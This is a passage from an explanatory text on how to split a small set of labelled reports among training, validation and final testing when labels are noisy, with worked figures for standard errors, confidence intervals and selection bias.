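The 60 validation reports provide 30 per class, the number at which the benefit of more validation data levelled off. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3.9 points, so they are enough to distinguish only recipes that differ a lot, such as training on expert labels alone and the two-step recipe. If the team compared ten students that were all truly 90% accurate and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 95.5% on average. The winner's validation score is therefore too high to report as its accuracy.

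That is why the team can't use the final test to make any decisions. With 126 of 140 reports correct, the score is 90%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 95%. If the team changes the recipe because of this result and tests again on the same reports, they become a second validation set, and the team needs new reports to get an unbiased score. The labeller also made only about 11 mistakes on these 140 reports, too few for a repeated-error test.

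There are too few random reports to fit a noise layer as well. The 60 validation reports and 30 random training reports would together contain about seven labeller mistakes, and including the 70 targeted reports would make the labeller's error rate look far higher than it is.

A team that chooses its training settings in advance could skip validation, as Zhu and colleagues did when they trained on clean items for a fixed number of steps. Their settings worked for RoBERTa on eight datasets but might not suit another model. The 60 reports could then move to the final test, which would narrow its margin of error from about five points either way to about four.
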